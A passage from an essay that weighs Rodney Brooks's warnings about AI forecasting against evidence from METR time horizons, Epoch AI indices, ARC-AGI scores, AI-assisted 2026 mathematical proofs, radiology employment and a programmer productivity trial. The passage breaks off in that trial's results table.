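The best-known measure of that is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the *AI 2027* team called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Brooks's warning applies directly to that kind of extrapolation.

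METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. The version in use for much of 2026 had 228 of them. Skilled people, typically about four per task, attempt it against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

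ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the AI's probability of success, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings. If β were 0.7, that would be about two doublings, so an AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours would have an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes.

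The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. A model can also be more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

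METR (2026) puts the doubling time in the original data at about seven months. In January 2026 METR added more long tasks, and the post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* compares the doubling times since 2023 before and after the change.

| Period and version | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original version | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, original version | 165 days | 4.6 times |
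| Since 2023, January 2026 version | 131 days | 6.9 times |

METR revised the plot again on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time before this revision at four months and reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially after it.

The original trend provides a simple test of the warning. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about three hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for that model, which had surprised Cotra, was about 12 hours, and even the low end of the range was well above three. Extending the exponential gave too low a forecast, and expecting growth to slow would have given an even lower one.

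### How far to trust the time horizon

The measure is least reliable for the newest models. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November revision, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

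Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty about how long each task takes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon raises the whole curve without changing its slope. However, the slope could be wrong if METR's testers on the harder tasks were also more skilled, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

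A more awkward problem is that some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with the time people need. Among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

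GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and the leading models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024. Some of the fast doublings in between may therefore have required only small increases in task difficulty. But this can't explain why the horizon kept doubling so fast afterward, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

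### Progress sped up after 2024

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units have no everyday meaning, but steady progress appears as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models gained about eight points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. The earliest part of the index is uncertain, especially before 2023, so the earlier pace is less certain than the later one.

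Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicts later data. Three of the four measures showed a clear acceleration. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

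Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so they provide little evidence about the pace of progress in other areas.

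The latest evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

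When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, all of these estimates are above 1, so none suggests a slowdown.

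*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Brooks's iPod example is different because iPods did not help Apple's engineers design better iPods.

### Two announcements of a wall

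"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus's March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, mainly argued against the hope that larger networks would be enough. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as the compute C used to train it increases, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Marcus objected that this observed pattern might not last, and that predicting words is different from understanding them. He pointed to models' false and unreliable statements, and urged engineers to combine neural networks with software that manipulates symbols by explicit rules.

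"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay, was wrong if its title is read as a forecast. Within four months the best score on the MATH benchmark had passed 50%, and a year after the essay OpenAI released GPT-4, which came from a much larger training run. Marcus was still right that size alone would not stop language models from making false statements. Some later gains also came from combining neural networks with conventional software, as he had recommended. Models now write and run programs to work out answers, and proof checkers test their mathematics.

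The second announcement came from closer to the industry, in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. There were good reasons to expect a slowdown, since each further 11% cut in the error takes ten times as much compute as the last, and developers were running short of good new text.

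These reports were largely right about pretraining. The following August, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jump in ability.

But another method was already taking over. In September 2024, OpenAI had released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model can then use more computation when answering a question, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts.

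A successor, o3, followed in December. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* reports that it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be hard for AI. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported that o3 had scored 75.7% with about 1/172 of the computation, which shows that extra computation at answering time helps, but that the last few points can require a lot of it.

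Greenblatt estimates that METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. The reports of a slowdown therefore came just before a year of faster progress. They were right about pretraining, but a forecaster who extended them to AI as a whole would have been wrong.

### One exponential or several shorter curves?

Epoch AI's pair of straight lines fits this history better than a single exponential. Returns from pretraining shrank, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over as the main source of progress. Computer chips went through a similar shift in the mid-2000s, when processors stopped getting much faster with each generation and manufacturers began putting several of them on each chip. A long exponential trend can consist of several S-shaped curves, with each new method starting to climb before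 the previous one levels off.

The warning that exponential trends stop can be correct about every method and still mislead about their combined progress. Even the iPod shows this. Apple advertised the 160 GB model as holding 40,000 songs. Ten doublings of that would be 41 million, and in 2017 Apple's streaming service offered more than 40 million songs to anyone with a phone and an internet connection. The close match is a coincidence, but the number of songs people could play on a portable device did keep rising after the storage trend ended in 2007, because streaming replaced the hard drive.

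Nothing guarantees that a replacement will arrive in time. Early in 2026, some observers expected progress to slow within a year or two because spending on reinforcement learning could not keep growing so quickly. It had started as a tiny share of the cost of training, so developers could multiply it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every answer. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that progress there had not begun to slow by October 2026. Even so, these observers made a much more useful argument than a general reminder that exponentials end, because they identified what would run out and roughly when.

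### Why 2% can be close to a steep climb

People can also mistake the shape of a benchmark score for the shape of progress. Epoch AI's statistical model treats the chance of answering a question correctly as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Under this formula, each equal gain in ability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04. If all the questions are equally hard and ability keeps growing at that pace, the score develops like this:

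| Steps of equal progress | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 8 | 86% |
| 9 | 93% |

The first step adds two points and the sixth adds about 18, although ability grows by the same amount in both. Someone who saw only the first step and drew a straight line through it would expect 20% after nine steps instead of 93%.

Leading models solved under 2% of FrontierMath's problems when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, about 41% by the end of 2025 and, after corrections to the problems, 94% by September 2026. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so their scores rise more gradually. A rise from 2% to 4% can be noise, since on a test of 300 questions it means getting twelve right instead of six.

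Under the same formula, scores flatten as they approach 100%, when few questions remain unsolved. Progress can then appear to have stopped even while ability is growing as fast as before.

### The limits now in view

The iPod's trend ended when demand ran out, but demand for AI shows little sign of doing so. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd thought a shortage of compute was holding growth back.

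Another limit is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. If developers find no good way to train models on work that a computer can't easily check, the exponential trend could continue in mathematics and programming without spreading much to other fields.

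The physical limits are chips and electricity. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase 1,024-fold in five years, more than the iPod's storage grew in ten. If chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, they would be about 5.4 times as efficient after five years, and a training run of the same length would need about 190 times as much power. If it draws 100 megawatts today, it would draw 19 gigawatts then, about the output of nineteen large nuclear reactors. A developer could hardly spread the work over enough extra months and sites to offset that increase. Factories for advanced chips also take years to build, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips.

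Growth in training compute will therefore probably slow within several years. AI's abilities could keep improving if algorithms continue to become more efficient, but researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That makes the shortage of power and chips a better reason to lower a forecast for 2031 than one for 2027.

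## Did AI systems stay narrow?

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure performance on particular tasks, and people readily take them as evidence of broader competence. Brooks's third warning is about this inference. If a person says that a photo shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume they also know what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption, but Brooks pointed out that they could only label images and could not answer questions.

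The argument goes back to *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), a short essay for the website Edge. One of its two examples was a program that captioned an image as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, but it could not tell which arrangements of eyes and feet were possible, so a collage of baby parts could fool it. It also could not tell a robot where to hold a bottle. The other example was chess. Dozens of laptop programs were rated higher than any human had ever been, and a person could practice against them. But they could not give lessons, because they could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with fewer good options.

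Linguists had used the same two words since the 1960s. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language competence and their use of it performance. A tired speaker makes slips, and a listener loses track of a sentence with too many nested clauses, although both know the grammar. AI systems turn out to do worse than their competence would allow, like the people in Chomsky's examples, and also to do tasks well without having the competence, like the machines in Brooks's.

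### Advice about inference and a forecast about AI

The warning can be read as advice not to infer wide ability from success at one task, or as a forecast that AI's abilities will stay narrow. The advice could be good even if the forecast is wrong, because a system with many abilities may still lack one that an observer assumes it has.

In 2017 Brooks wrote only that "today's" systems were incredibly narrow, which was true. The 2015 essay went further and said people were grossly overestimating what machines could do "today and in the next few decades", which includes 2026.

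Brooks also gave a reason to expect narrowness to last. He wrote in the 2017 essay that every use of machine learning needed its own training data, its own code for preparing the input and its own learning structure, all designed by engineers for that problem. When Brooks visited DeepMind in June 2017, he asked how AlphaGo would have done if the organizers had enlarged the board from 19 by 19 to 29 by 29 on the day of the match. His hosts said the program would have failed even on an 18 by 18 board. Someone who expected this to continue would have predicted many specialized programs in 2026, each with its own team of engineers.

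### How one network came to do many tasks

Developers found a single training task that covers many others: predicting what comes next in a large body of text. The text includes recipes, court rulings, computer programs, translated sentences and arguments. A network must have learned some French to predict the word after "the French for cheese is", and being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum. Developers don't have to label the data for each skill, because the next word in the text is always the right answer.

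OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about eight million web pages. It could translate, summarize and answer questions, usually badly, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. GPT-3, a year later, had more than 100 times as many adjustable connections, and users could give it a new task by typing a description and a few examples. Developers then trained such models further to follow instructions, and added images to the training data. A current assistant can look at Brooks's photo, caption it and answer the frisbee questions. General-purpose models can even steer robots, though not reliably.

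So the need for a custom design for every problem, which Brooks described as an obstacle in 2017, had largely disappeared within about five years. Critics could still object that the new models imitated understanding without having much of it, and Marcus tried to show this with test questions.

### Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, such as naming what you start when you drop matches on kindling and logs in a fireplace. He called the errors "a clear sign" that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. By 2022, GPT-3 could solve most of the problems.

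Marcus wrote a new list of 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and concluded that more data makes language more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". About a year later, GPT-4 solved most of the problems. In early 2025 he asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of the American states, and it left several out. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which subscribers could already use, listed all 50 and made none of the other mistakes Marcus had found.

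A model's success on a published question is weak evidence by itself, because the question and its answer may have been in its training data. That might explain some of GPT-4's improvement, but it cannot explain o1's table, because OpenAI released o1 before Marcus posted his complaint. The errors were real each time, but they were a poor guide to what the next model would get wrong.

Scott Alexander, who had tested the newer models on some of these questions, got Marcus to put probabilities on their disagreement. According to *Open Thread 228* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Marcus gave a 10% chance that AI could reach full AGI without a paradigm shift, and 20% without some form of symbol manipulation. Alexander's figures were 40% and 66%. Marcus also objected to Alexander's description of his view, saying that he considered GPT-3's mistakes evidence against the method but had never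 called them proof. Nobody can score these probabilities until people agree on what would count as AGI.

### Alexander's bet on image generators

A bet that Alexander made in June 2022 did have a deadline. Image generators at the time often confused the relations between objects. When asked for a horse riding an astronaut, they tended to draw an astronaut riding a horse. Marcus and others took this as a sign that the programs matched words to pictures without understanding how the words in a sentence relate to each other.

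Alexander bet a reader named Vitor $100 that this would change within three years. They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if a generator got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures for at least three of the five prompts.

That September he announced that Google's Imagen had already done it, but he withdrew the claim after readers disputed his reading of the pictures. In July 2025 Alexander reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms before the deadline and that Vitor had conceded. The early announcement is a small example of the mistake Brooks warned about, since an enthusiast saw success in pictures that other people judged to be wrong. But the outcome of the bet went against the expectation that generators would keep muddling these relations. One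 picture in ten is a lenient standard, so the result showed that generators could draw such scenes but was much weaker evidence of how reliably they did it.

### ARC and the learning of new tasks

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test to avoid the problem of familiar questions. Chollet argued that high skill is little evidence of intelligence if developers can produce it by adding training data, and that a test should measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of colored grids, such as a scattered pattern and the same pattern made symmetrical. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles require basic ideas such as objects and counting, but almost no knowledge of the world.

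ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The scores changed as follows.

| Test | Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% |
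| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Winning contest entry | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | Winning contest entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Winning contest entry | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The later contest scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives a result for each of two set-ups of the model. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months, compared with five years for the original test.

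Each new version of the ARC-AGI puzzles brought scores back down. The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, months after a preview version had scored 87.5% on the original puzzles. Anyone who took the earlier score as a measure of o3's general ability to learn new tasks would have been badly wrong, so the advice against inferring competence from performance held up. But a forecast that AI systems would stay narrow did not, because scores on the new puzzles rose too.

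Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and some of their success is due to their designers' choices. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with an openly available language model. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents wrote and tested programs that might transform the grids, and another program revised their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the results to many such choices and says no single one was decisive. This is still fairly close to Brooks's description of engineers tailoring a system to its problem, although the underlying language model was not built for puzzles.

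Astra's result needed less tailoring. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each unfamiliar game in a compact logical notation it invented as it played, then used the notation to plan. Marcus had long said that AI would need to manipulate symbols, so he could fairly count this as support. But he had also expected that engineers would have to build the symbol-manipulating machinery separately, and here a language model produced the symbols itself.

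### Open problems solved in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI systems didn't stay narrow comes from mathematics, because a system can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training data. Mathematicians used Lean to check three notable results from the last months of 2026. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, called a kernel, can verify every step.

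OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that it came with a Lean certificate. Three human researchers had hurried to publish a weaker result before the proof appeared, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns systems of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Under the conjecture, when the variables have enough possible values, no efficient method can distinguish systems in which nearly all constraints can hold at once from systems in which hardly any can, unless a vast range of other hard problems also have efficient solutions. This implies that a standard approximation method is about the best there is for many optimization problems.

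The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the standard estimate. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day.

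The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than a single point, into itself. On December 2 Anthropic published a counterexample found by an internal Claude model. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate proof-checking kernels. It also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original question, which a kernel can't check because it only establishes that a proof fits its statement.

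The results also spanned many fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 188 papers from OpenAI's October release in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related fields. One shows that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colors, and another gives a faster way to multiply matrices. No human mathematician works at that level in so many areas.

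People still did part of the work. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might combine, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Brooks, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger in January 2025, said that we were not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs. Alpöge's account is consistent with that, but anyone who took Brooks to mean that AI would not soon make major discoveries was mistaken.

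The forecast that AI would stay narrow failed by the standard of 2017, when "narrow" meant a program that could caption a photo but not say what a frisbee was. These results could still be seen as success in only one field. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, and a model that can prove deep theorems might still be poor at work that a computer can't check.

### Uneven ability

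The advice about inference held up better. KataGo, for example, is an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, but in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against it. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for weaknesses. An ordinary club player would have noticed the danger. Years of victories over the strongest opponents had not revealed this weakness.

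The mathematical results of 2026 also contain gaps. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and patched 14 others the day after its October release because of errors with plus and minus signs, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Those 17 are about 2% of the 722 documents in the release, and human papers contain sign errors too. But if a colleague solved problems that difficult, a mathematician would not expect to have to check the signs. Fortnow notes OpenAI's caution that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

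The AI systems were even weaker at explaining their work. Aaronson wrote that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs when they came out. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper unclear and full of references to earlier work without any explanation of their relevance. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Brooks made the same complaint in 2015 about chess programs, which won but could not teach. The comparison has limits, because language models explain ordinary mathematics well, and Anthropic's researchers were able to read and confirm the paper on the invariant subspace problem.

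Small changes to easy problems can also cause errors. Apple's *GSM-Symbolic*, presented in 2025, added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The accuracy of o1-preview, the best model tested, fell by about 17 percentage points. The distracting sentences in Jia and Liang's 2017 reading test had lowered scores by 39 points on average. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the weakness seems to have shrunk without disappearing.

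Made-up facts are a more persistent problem. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and it was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. A small version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time, but it declined to answer about half of the questions and was wrong on only 26%. According to OpenAI, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess. Readers trust fluent replies more than they should because a person who answered every question with equal confidence would usually know more than a quarter of the answers.

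The kiwi and factual tests used models that are now at least a year old. What happened to Marcus's lists is a reason not to assume that the newest models make the same mistakes. The sign errors and unreadable proofs, however, do come from the newest models.

In 2017, an observer could infer almost nothing about a program's other abilities from a good result, since captioning photos and knowing about frisbees had no connection inside the program. Today, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can summarize their scores on a single scale. A new model that sets a record in mathematics will probably also be better than its predecessor at programming. But this inference is less reliable than it would be for a person, and it is least reliable for things that people consider too easy to be worth testing.

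### When failures mislead

A model may also score low on a test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. The psychologist Chaz Firestone made this point in 2020 by applying Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to machines. If a hungry, distracted student fails an exam, we don't conclude that the student never learned the subject. Firestone argued that comparisons of people and machines should also allow for limits unrelated to the ability being tested.

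Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), shows how easily this can go wrong. It reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero on puzzles past a certain size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move needed to transfer a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767. Alex Lawsen replied that a list this long exceeded the models' output limit, and that they did far better when asked for a short program to print the moves. He also found that some larger versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, but the models were still given a zero for not solving them.

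The clearest recent case is GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that the model did badly on these games although it had settled a longstanding conjecture in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The official harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning after each move. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed.

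OpenAI stood to benefit from that conclusion, but ARC Prize later ran its own tests of Astra and found a gap just as large. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 30% to 100% when run inside a more elaborate agent system.

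These corrections raise the question of how much help a model can receive before the ability belongs partly to the people who built the harness. Letting a model remember its own reasoning adds no information about the puzzle, and people take the test with their memories intact. A harness that contained strategies for grid games would add such information. NVIDIA describes its system as general-purpose, but its headline result measures the whole system and is weaker evidence of what Claude Opus 5 can do elsewhere.

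The best score under a fair set-up is the better guide to what AI will soon be able to do, because developers tend to remove this kind of obstacle quickly. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model today needs the score from the set-up they will use, which for Astra could be 55% instead of nearly 100%.

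## Do high test scores carry over to real work?

Even a fair test covers only part of what an expert does in a working day, so a system can match experts on the test and still be unable to do their job. Brooks's warning against mistaking performance for competence applies here. The best-known case concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

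In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research group had set the ImageNet record four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the two prominent AI researchers on stage with him did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training, and the prediction has held up better.

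In 2017 a Stanford group reported that its network CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that similar networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals not represented in the training data. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped them predict pneumonia because it was much more common at some hospitals than at others.

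Later systems also helped in real clinics. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 80,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual practice of two radiologists reading each scan. Using AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. At the Mayo Clinic, one tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on every kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

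In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had meant only image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). On that reading, his prediction had partly come true within ten years, since AI matched or beat radiologists on some kinds of scan. But his advice to stop training radiologists was bad. A radiology residency takes five or six years in the United States, so someone who took it and chose another specialty in 2016 missed out on a shortage of radiologists.

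The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to a count cited in AI Forecast Ledger. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed gives a lower figure for growth, about 10% over the past ten years. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology jobs were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, which uses that kidney tool, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

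One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. They advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures such as guiding a catheter through a blood vessel. Other reasons are legal. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a tumor.

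Doctors also order more scans than before. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Suppose reading scans and writing reports takes 60% of radiologists' time, and AI halves that time. Work that needed 100 radiologists would then need 70. If the caseload also grew by 25%, the work would need about 88 (70 × 1.25), so doubling the speed of the main task would reduce the number of jobs by only an eighth.

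A forecaster who heeded Brooks's warning in 2016 would have expected image-reading AI to lack the rest of a radiologist's skills, and would have made a better forecast than Hinton's. But the warning only partly explains why Hinton was wrong. The payment rules would have protected radiologists for some time even from a much more capable system. Demand for medical care was also rising because Americans were getting older and more of them had health insurance, and AI increased the demand for scans instead of reducing it.

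Some radiologists still see little benefit from AI. Andrew Moriarity told Issue Number One (2026) that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as normal cars, and that AI in healthcare was closer to that stage than to the driverless cars of 2026.

### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

Hospitals differ in too many ways for us to tell from their staffing how much AI helps, but a randomized trial can measure that directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial by METR. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, which typically took about two hours each. METR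 randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

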